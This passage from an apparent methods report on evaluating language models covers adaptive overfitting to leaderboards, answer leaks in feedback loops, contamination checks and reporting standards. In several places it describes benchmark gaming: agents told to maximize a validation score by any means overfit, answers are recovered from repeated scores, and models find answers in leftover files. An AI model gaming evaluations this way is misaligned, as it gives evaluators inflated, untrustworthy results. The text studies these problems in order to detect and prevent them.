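A second algorithm in the paper, SparseValidate, relies on counting instead of noise. If all the replies the analyst has received can be written in k bits, there are at most 2^k different sets of replies, and so at most 2^k analyses the analyst could run next. If each has a probability β of giving a misleading result on a random test set, the probability that any of them does is at most 2^k × β. Ten bits of feedback multiply the risk by at most 1,024, while 500 bits, enough to answer 500 yes-or-no questions, make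 the guarantee useless.

#### The Ladder

In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) adapted this idea to competitions with a public ranking of the best scores. Kaggle, a company that hosts such competitions, mainly limited how often people could submit and how precisely it reported their scores. Blum and Hardt show that under Kaggle's approach, the worst-case error grows with the square root of the number of submissions, much as in the example with random answers.

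The Ladder reports a new score only if it beats the competitor's previous best by a set margin. Otherwise it repeats the previous best. With a margin of 2 points and a previous best of 60%, a submission that scores 61.8% gets the reply "60%". One that scores 62.4% gets "62%", because the Ladder also rounds to the nearest multiple of the margin. Changing one answer out of 500 moves accuracy by only 0.2 points, so the reply is "60%" whether the change was right or wrong.

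With a suitable margin, the Ladder's error is at most on the order of

(log(kn) / n)^(1/3),

where k is the number of submissions and n the number of test items. The number of submissions now appears only inside a logarithm, so it hardly matters. The size of the test matters a lot. For 500 items, n^(−1/3) is already 0.13, or 13 points, before the logarithm and any constants, and halving it takes eight times as many items. Hardt (2017), in *Climbing a shaky ladder*, improved the rate to n^(−0.4) with a randomized version, which for 500 items gives 0.08. The theory therefore promises little for benchmarks of the size that feedback studies usually use.

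The guarantee also assumes one account per competitor. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) found that the number of test items the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts. A developer who runs 20 agents against the same benchmark and lets them share notes is in effect using 20 accounts.

### How much overfitting happens in practice

These results describe the worst case, and ordinary competitors seem to overfit far less. A 2019 analysis of Kaggle competitions by Roelofs and colleagues found little overfitting to the public rankings in most of them. Blum and Hardt also found little in the one competition whose submissions they examined. The Ladder and Kaggle's own method ranked its competitors nearly the same, with no statistically significant differences.

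Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, studied whether AI agents also avoid overfitting. They had Claude Opus develop machine-learning models for eight tasks and check each version against a validation set. They attribute the lack of overfitting to the fact that good strategies can be described briefly. A long series of experiments usually ends in a few familiar choices, which can't hold much information about particular test items.

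To test this, they had one agent summarize the winning strategy in at most 32 or 64 tokens. A fresh agent then tried to reproduce the result from only the summary and the training data. Summaries of 32 tokens were largely enough. In another experiment, an agent that learned only whether each version beat its previous best did as well as or better than agents that saw the full score.

A one-bit reply can still leak answers. In the attack on yes-or-no questions, "better" or "not better" reveals an answer as surely as the exact score does. Bertran and colleagues get their guarantee by also limiting the agent to 50 checks and 7 improvements. With 5,000 validation items, this guaranteed that the score was within 2.4 points of the true value at the first improvement and within 4.7 points at the seventh. With 500 items, the same formula gives 7.5 and 15 points.

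The agents did overfit when the researchers set them up to. Given access to the validation data and told to maximize the validation score by any means, they produced 102 improved versions, 38 of which did more than 10% better on the validation data than on held-out data. These gaps disappeared when a fresh agent worked from the short summary.

The same check could be useful for an agent that keeps notes. The evaluator would shorten the notes to a few general lines and run the agent on new items. If the gain remains, the notes probably contain a method. If it disappears, the notes may have contained answers, though shortening them may also have removed useful detail.

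Small tuning sets are a more ordinary danger, because they can inflate a score without anyone attacking it. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a judge prompt that its developers tuned on 15 directories of code until the judge matched human labels 80% of the time. On the full set of 54 repositories, it matched them 51.9% of the time. If the 15 were part of the 54, the judge matched the labels on 12 of the 15 used for tuning but only 16 of the other 39, or 41%. Developers who try enough versions of a prompt on 15 examples will usually find one that does well on those examples.

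New topics make a better test of a tuned prompt than new questions on the topics used for tuning. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) therefore kept the topics of its test tasks out of the tuning set. Its protocol can detect overfitting but doesn't prevent it.

Even a clean split can't remove what the tuning model already knows about a public benchmark. *Simplicity is Enough* (2026) warns that a capable model may write this knowledge into the prompts it produces. The agent that uses the prompt then benefits from another model's contamination, so the evaluator has to check both models.

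### Private items and separate tuning data

The most direct protection is to keep some of the items secret. *QuArch* (2025), a benchmark on computer architecture, has a representative private subset. To be ranked, researchers must submit their model for testing on that subset. A model that does well on the public items but poorly on the private ones was probably exposed to the public ones before the test.

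Keeping a subset private limits what competitors can read, but they still see their scores. If they can submit as often as they like, they can work out the answers to private yes-or-no questions from those scores as easily as the answers to public ones. A private subset therefore needs a limit on submissions or a mechanism like the Ladder.

Published transcripts can also reveal private items. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) describes a project that deliberately avoided storing the question text of a restricted benchmark. A check before release still found 5,669 matches with the questions across 198 files, because the model had restated the questions in its reasoning. Critiques in a feedback evaluation would need the same check, since a feedback giver is likely to quote the problem and may discuss its solution.

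Developers can also tune a system without using the benchmark at all. *SeekJudge* (Wan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that judges whether an AI agent has completed a task on a computer. A model searched for good versions of two prompts. It scored versions of one against about 20 agent runs that a person had labeled, and versions of the other against GPT-5.5's descriptions of about 1,000 runs. Neither search used the benchmarks' answers, so the prompts could not adapt to them.

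Another part of the system did use the labels. Wan and colleagues fitted a small statistical model, which turns seven scores for each run into a final verdict, to the labels of the same three benchmarks on which they reported results. To see how much this mattered, they divided the data into five parts and judged each part with a version fitted to the other four. The F1 scores on the three benchmarks went from 76.6% to 75.9%, from 74.2% to 75.8%, and from 85.1% to 84.6%. The overlap made little difference here, probably because a model with only seven inputs can't memorize much.

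### A test with a known ceiling

*CapBencher* (2026) publishes the benchmark in a form that makes overfitting visible. Each question has several correct answers, and the benchmark records only one of them, chosen at random. For example, a question might be "Work out 6 × 7, then add either 0 or 1." Both 42 and 43 are correct, but a coin toss decides which one the benchmark records.

If a coin flip decides which of two answers is recorded as correct for each question, a model's expected score can't exceed 50% without information about the recorded answers, even if it can solve every problem. A score well above that suggests that the model has seen the recorded answers or that someone has tuned it against them.

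Suppose a model scores 60% on 400 such questions. At the ceiling, the standard error is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 400) = 0.025,

or 2.5 points. The score is 10 points above the ceiling, which is four standard errors. A perfect solver with no knowledge of the recorded answers would do this well about once in 25,000 tests. If the model can solve every problem, a score of 60% also gives an estimate of how many recorded answers it knows. Knowing a share s of them would raise its expected score to 0.5 + 0.5s, so s is about 20%, or 80 questions.

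Checking for scores above the 50% ceiling is much less sensitive to memorization in weaker models. A model that can solve 70% of the problems has an expected score of 35% without memorization. If it had also memorized 20% of the recorded answers, its expected score would be 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.35 = 48%, which is 13 points too high but still under the ceiling. A score below 50% therefore doesn't prove that a model is uncontaminated.

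When a solver gets feedback on an item and can try it again, the ceiling applies only to first attempts. A solver that answers 42 and learns that it was wrong can try 43, so with two attempts per question, a perfect solver would reach 100% without any leak.

The coin tosses would still be a good test of memory across items on first attempts. They are independent, so lessons from other questions can make the agent better at arithmetic but can't help it guess the next coin. If an agent with memory scores clearly above 50% on its first attempts, some of the recorded answers must have reached it, perhaps through a repeated pass or a duplicate item. The same check would detect a competitor who recovered the answers from the scores.

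### Transfer and the use of a hint

A clean result on held-out items shows whether an improvement carries over, but not whether the solver made good use of a hint on the item where it received one. A solver that keeps no notes should score the same on held-out items before and after feedback, however well it used that feedback on the original items.

Suppose a solver learns from its feedback that the marking program accepts only fractions in lowest terms, and writes this down. Its score on held-out questions rises from 60% to 66%. The gain is real, but the solver may not have corrected any errors in its reasoning. To find out whether it did, the evaluator has to go back to the original items, with a retry control and a check for leaks.

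A held-out test without feedback can't confirm a developer's claim that training has made a model better at using feedback in general. The evaluator has to give hints on the held-out items too, and compare how much the hints improve results over plain retries before and after training. If a model keeps a memory, each item can be used this way only once for that model, because afterward the model has received feedback on it.

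## What a report of a feedback evaluation should state

Suppose a paper announces that feedback raised a model's accuracy from 60% to 84%. Most readers can't rerun the test, because the questions may be private or the provider may have changed the model. They have to judge the four premises from what the paper tells them, so it should state the following:

| Premise | What to state | Why |
|---|---|---|
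| 1. The rise exceeds what retries would give | acc@1 beside acc@k, for every k | acc@k can't fall, so it means little without its starting point |
| | the attempt limit and the computation used | runs with the same limit can differ widely in cost |
| | the stopping rule, and which answer counts | stopping at the first correct answer protects it from later changes |
| | how much of the conversation the solver sees | a failed attempt in view can anchor the next one |
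| | the result of the retry control | it shows what the solver gains without comments |
| 2. The feedback didn't supply the answer | who or what gave the feedback, and its reference access | a giver that has seen the answer can pass it on |
| | all prompts in full | better instructions on the retry can produce a gain by themselves |
| | the masking rules | a mask may hide the answer but leave the steps that lead to it |
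| | the leak rate, its unit, and the judge's instructions and errors | a low rate per message can be a high rate per recovered item |
| | results with and without leaks | they show whether the conclusion depends on leaks |
| 3. The solver didn't already have the answer | the contamination checks, and how much contamination they could detect | a clean result from a weak check proves little |
| 4. The improvement lasts | the held-out result, or a statement that the claim doesn't need one | a score on items that had feedback can't show transfer |
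| All | the uncertainty of each difference | an interval for one score doesn't give the interval for a difference |

The scores at every k are useful because most of the gain comes early. Cupiał and colleagues found that, depending on the benchmark, the second attempt alone accounted for 31% to 58% of the gain over ten attempts, and the first five attempts accounted for 71% to 87%. A score after ten attempts is therefore a poor predictor of what a user who comments once can expect.

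### Which answer counts

A feedback loop can produce several answers to each question, and the rule for choosing one can change the score a lot. In *SVR*, Chen, Lin and Wang (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3.5-2B, to judge its own answers. After each attempt, the model outputs a verdict on whether the answer is correct and a confidence score. It stops when it judges a complete answer correct with a confidence of at least 0.85, and otherwise tries again, up to a limit of ten attempts. Its training used the reference answers, but the loop does not use them during the test.

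The researchers also ran the model for all ten attempts on each of the 1,319 test questions in GSM8K. At least one of the ten answers was right for 92.5% of the questions, but the tenth answer was right for only 73.6%. On about 250 questions, the model gave the right answer in an earlier attempt but a wrong one in the tenth.

A paper could report either figure as "accuracy after ten attempts". The higher one is acc@10, the accuracy you would get by using an oracle label to stop each conversation at its first correct answer. The lower one is the accuracy a user would get by always taking the last answer.

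Chen and colleagues prevent this confusion by defining first-turn, any-turn and final accuracy separately. Their headline score on GSM8K, 81.3%, counts the answer at which the model itself stopped. They also state that they used "no majority voting, best-of-turn selection, reference-assisted choice, or retrospective oracle selection". If every feedback study included such a statement, readers would know whether the reference answer helped choose the final answer.

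The main results use a confidence threshold of 0.85, which gave the highest average accuracy of the ten thresholds tried on the same seven benchmarks. A report of such a comparison should also state whether the researchers fixed the threshold before seeing the results.

The paper also shows why the number of attempts is a poor measure of computation. On average, the model made about 1.4 times as many attempts per olympiad problem as per arithmetic puzzle (3.7 versus 2.7), but used almost five times as many tokens (16,180 versus 3,460).

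A report should also state how much of its previous response the model saw when it retried. In this study, each retry prompt included the previous response, cut to between 512 and 900 characters depending on the kind of task. A single response could run to thousands of tokens, so "the model saw its previous attempt" would be misleading.

### Results with and without leaks

*Investigating Learner-Aware Design of LLM-Generated Educational Feedback* is a good model for reporting leaks, although it tested people rather than language models. In the study, 321 high-school students answered multiple-choice biology questions and revised their wrong answers after reading feedback from GPT-5. The researchers compared six styles of feedback. They read all 222 messages, found 29 that indirectly suggested the correct answer, and excluded the responses to those messages from the main analysis. They explained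 the exclusion and repeated the analysis on all the data.

The share of first revisions that were correct, in percent, was:

| Feedback style | All messages | Without leaking messages |
|---|---|---|
| Standard explanation | 65.7 | 64.2 |
| Highlighted keywords | 53.0 | 58.2 |
| Full coverage of the reasoning | 53.2 | 52.9 |
| Additional knowledge | 52.1 | 52.1 |
| Praise and encouragement | 46.6 | 48.6 |
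| Concrete revision steps | 49.0 | 46.9 |

The standard explanation did best in both analyses. With all messages included, it was significantly better than each of the other five styles. Without the leaking messages, its advantage over two of them, keywords and full coverage, was no longer significant.

The published figures suggest different reasons for the two changes. For keywords, the estimated disadvantage fell by about half (from −0.53 to −0.25 on the scale of the statistical model), so the excluded responses had clearly affected the estimate. For full coverage, the estimate hardly changed (−0.52 to −0.47), but the number of responses fell by a fifth, which is probably the main reason the result lost significance. Readers could not have seen this if the paper had reported only which differences were significant.

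The counts also imply that, surprisingly, students revised correctly slightly less often after messages that leaked the answer (51%) than after other messages (54%). The leaks, which were especially common on questions that asked students to match items, may have been too indirect to help much, or they may have occurred on harder questions. In either case, the number of leaks alone would have been a poor guide to how much they affected the scores.

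A leak rate also depends on whether it counts messages or revisions. Only 2 of the 37 keyword messages (5%) leaked, but they preceded 51 of the 204 first revisions (25%). Each message belonged to a particular answer option, so one attached to a popular wrong answer reached many students.

A report has to state whether it excluded leaks or counted them as failures, because the two methods can give different results. In the running example, 18 of the 120 recovered items followed a flagged message. Counting those 18 as failures cuts the effect of feedback from 10 points to 6.4. Suppose the solver also recovered 9 of the 18 in the retry control. Excluding all 18 from both runs then leaves 402 of 482 correct with feedback and 361 of 482 in the control, an effect of 8.5 points.

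### A checklist for self-correction research

Kamoi and colleagues ended their 2024 survey with a checklist for research on self-correction. Under this checklist, every study must name its research question, describe any fine-tuning in detail, and keep oracle information such as reference answers out of the process. A study of whether a model can improve on its best first answer must also give the first attempt a strong prompt. If the model may use tools when it revises, the first attempt should also benefit from them as far as possible. A study that claims to beat other methods must compare its method with strong alternatives that use a similar amount of computation.

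The checklist has no item on auditing or reporting leaks. It rules out reference answers altogether, so it doesn't cover studies that deliberately show them to the feedback giver. Answers can also leak in a study that follows this rule, because a capable feedback giver may solve the problem itself and pass on the answer.

Kamoi and colleagues recommend measuring the quality of the feedback directly, for example by how accurately it detects errors. But this measure could give a high score to feedback that leaks part of the solution. In the sum-of-cubes problem, "xy is 16, not 32" identifies the error perfectly and leaves the solver almost nothing to do.

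The requirement to compare methods using similar amounts of compute applies only to claims that a method beats others. For a claim that a model can correct itself, a comparison with its first answer satisfies the checklist. That comparison is enough only if oracle labels aren't used to stop the model from changing correct answers.

These gaps are understandable in a checklist written for models that correct themselves. The survey's shorter list for negative results can be applied to feedback evaluations with little change. According to this list, researchers who report that self-correction fails should have used strong self-correction prompts, and should disclose whether the model lacked tools that a real application would have. Similarly, a study that finds no benefit from feedback should show that the feedback was correct and specific enough to be useful.

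### What official guidance asks for

General guidance on AI evaluation covers many of the items in the table, but not the ones specific to feedback. The most detailed recent example is *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union. It is written for independent evaluators who run existing benchmarks.

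Several of its recommendations apply directly to feedback evaluations:

- Evaluators should say how they combine several attempts at an item into one score, because a majority vote measures something different from success on any attempt.
- They should keep full logs of both the model under test and any judge model, along with the model version, provider, prompts and settings.
- They should compare a judge's decisions with human judgments on a representative sample.
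- They should report uncertainty and watch for models that find benchmark answers online or in leftover files.

The guide also tells evaluators to tune prompts and settings on different items from those they use for the final score. It calls failing to do this one of the most common and consequential mistakes. In a feedback evaluation, the advice applies to the feedback giver's prompt as well as the solver's.

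The guide suggests starting with 70% to 80% of the items for tuning and 20% to 30% for the final test, though it says the absolute numbers matter more than the percentages. For a feedback evaluation with 500 questions, this split would leave too few for the final test. The 10-point effect in the running example has a 95% interval of about 6.8 to 13.2 points with all 500 questions, but the interval would widen to about 3 to 17 points with 100 questions and the same pattern of results. Tuning on a separate set of similar questions would leave all 500 for the final test.

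The guide defines multi-turn evaluations but doesn't cover feedback between attempts. Its advice doesn't include reporting what the feedback giver saw, what retries without feedback would have achieved, or whether the messages gave answers away. An evaluator could follow all of it and still report the rise from 60% to 84% without a retry control or a leak audit.

For agents that use tools, the International Network refers evaluators to other guidance, including a 2025 paper by Zhu and colleagues with a checklist for agent benchmark developers. The network also builds on AI 800-2, a guide to automated benchmark evaluations from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced the first public draft in January 2026, with comments due by March 31. The voluntary guide includes a section on analyzing and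 reporting results. It still appears to be a draft, and the network's July 2026 document links to that first version.

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) opened another draft for comment in November, this one on uplift studies, which measure how much AI improves people's performance on a task compared with what they could do without it. These studies need a control group for the same reason that a feedback evaluation needs a retry control.

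NIST offers a more specific method for handling uncertainty in a separate publication, AI 800-3. NIST tested 22 models on three benchmarks and used a statistical model that also estimates each item's difficulty. A similar approach could suit feedback evaluations, where four failed retries on one hard question aren't four independent pieces of evidence.

### A sample report

A report for the running example could fit in one table. The settings and some of the counts are invented, like the example itself.

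| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Comments help this solver correct its mistakes on questions of this kind. |
| Feedback giver | A language model that saw the question, the failed attempt and the final answer, but no worked solution. |
| Prompts | Printed in full. We tuned them on 50 other questions. |
| History | The solver saw its last attempt and the last message, both uncut. |
| Stopping rule | The loop ended at the first correct answer or after five attempts. An item counts as solved if any attempt was correct. |
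| Accuracy with feedback | acc@1 to acc@5: 60%, 72%, 78%, 82%, 84%. |
| Retry control | Same first attempts and limit, with only a notice that the answer was wrong. acc@5: 74%. |
| Effect of feedback | 10 points (95% interval 6.8 to 13.2). The solver recovered 60 items only with feedback and 10 only in the control. |
| Computation | 1,040 solver attempts and 540 messages with feedback; 1,150 solver attempts in the control. Token counts in the appendix. |
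| Masking | A program hid numbers equal to the final answer, but not intermediate results. |
| Leaks | A judge flagged 18 of 540 messages, affecting 18 of 120 recovered items. It caught 60 of 100 planted leaks. People confirmed all 18 flags. |
| Effect without leaks | 6.4 points if flagged recoveries count as failures; 4.0 after allowing for leaks the judge missed. |
| Contamination | The solver recovered 60% of its failures on questions from before its training cutoff (90 of 150) and 60% on later ones (30 of 50). A detector found nothing, but couldn't reliably detect fewer than about 84 contaminated questions. |
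| Held-out items | Not tested. The solver keeps no memory, and we claim no lasting improvement. |

The accuracy row shows a gain of 24 points, but the rest of the table shows that feedback accounts for between 4 and 10 of them, depending on how much the leaks helped.

The control made more attempts than the run with feedback because it solved fewer questions early and had more to retry. If its 70 recoveries were split 35, 17, 11 and 7 across successive rounds, it needed 650 retries, compared with 540 in the run with feedback. The feedback run also had to generate 540 messages, so readers need the token counts to tell which run used more compute.

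The estimate of 4.0 points is uncertain. A judge that catches 60 of 100 planted leaks could plausibly have a true detection rate anywhere from 50% to 69%. The 18 flags would then imply between 26 and 36 leaked recoveries, which would put the effect between 2.8 and 4.8 points. Chance differences between the two runs add more uncertainty. If half of the leaked items were also recovered in the control, the 95% interval around the 4.0 points would run from about 0.7 to 7.3, even with the detection rate fixed at 60%. The report supports the claim that comments helped, but only weakly supports the claim that they helped by means other than leaks.

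### Publishing the evidence without exposing the test

Publishing every transcript can ruin the test, because it would expose the questions and most of the answers to anyone who trains a model, not just to a provider that keeps logs.

This is a good argument against publishing all transcripts immediately, but not against publishing the prompts. A prompt template has a blank where the question goes, so it reveals nothing about the test unless it includes worked examples from the test. For example, Chen and colleagues print their templates with placeholders for the question and the previous solution. The masking rules, the judge's instructions and the stopping rule are equally safe to publish.

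Evaluators can also publish a table of results without the question text. For each item, the table would list an arbitrary ID number, which attempt succeeded in each run, and whether the judge flagged a leak. Readers could then recompute every accuracy and interval in the sample report. Publishing the table is less safe if the questions are public and only the answers are secret, because someone who matched the rows to the questions could rerun the solver and use the table to work out which answers were right.

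Readers need to see some of the feedback to judge its quality, so the evaluator can publish a random sample of transcripts and retire those questions from the test. The evaluator should draw the sample by a rule fixed in advance, since otherwise it would be easy to choose flattering examples. A small sample shows what typical feedback looks like but can miss rare leaks, so it can't replace an audit.

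Another remedy is to release everything once the benchmark is no longer in use. In the meantime, the evaluator can publish a cryptographic hash of the transcripts, a short code computed from the files that would change if anyone altered them, so that readers can later confirm they received the originals. The drawback is that few people may still be using the model by the time outsiders can check the result.

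For results that matter now, the best option is to let independent auditors read all the transcripts under a confidentiality agreement. They could rerun the leak audit with their own judge and publish the counts without the questions. They should run that judge on machines the evaluator controls, or the audit could expose the test. The evaluator shouldn't be able to veto their findings, though it could check their report for test questions before publication.

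A single public testing body could hold the questions, run the tests and audit the feedback. NIST has started a program that tests models on data their developers haven't seen, beginning with models that process both images and text. The program is meant to assess models more objectively than public benchmarks can, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. If such a program gave models feedback between attempts, it would need to keep the feedback as secure as the questions and give developers their scores but not the transcripts.
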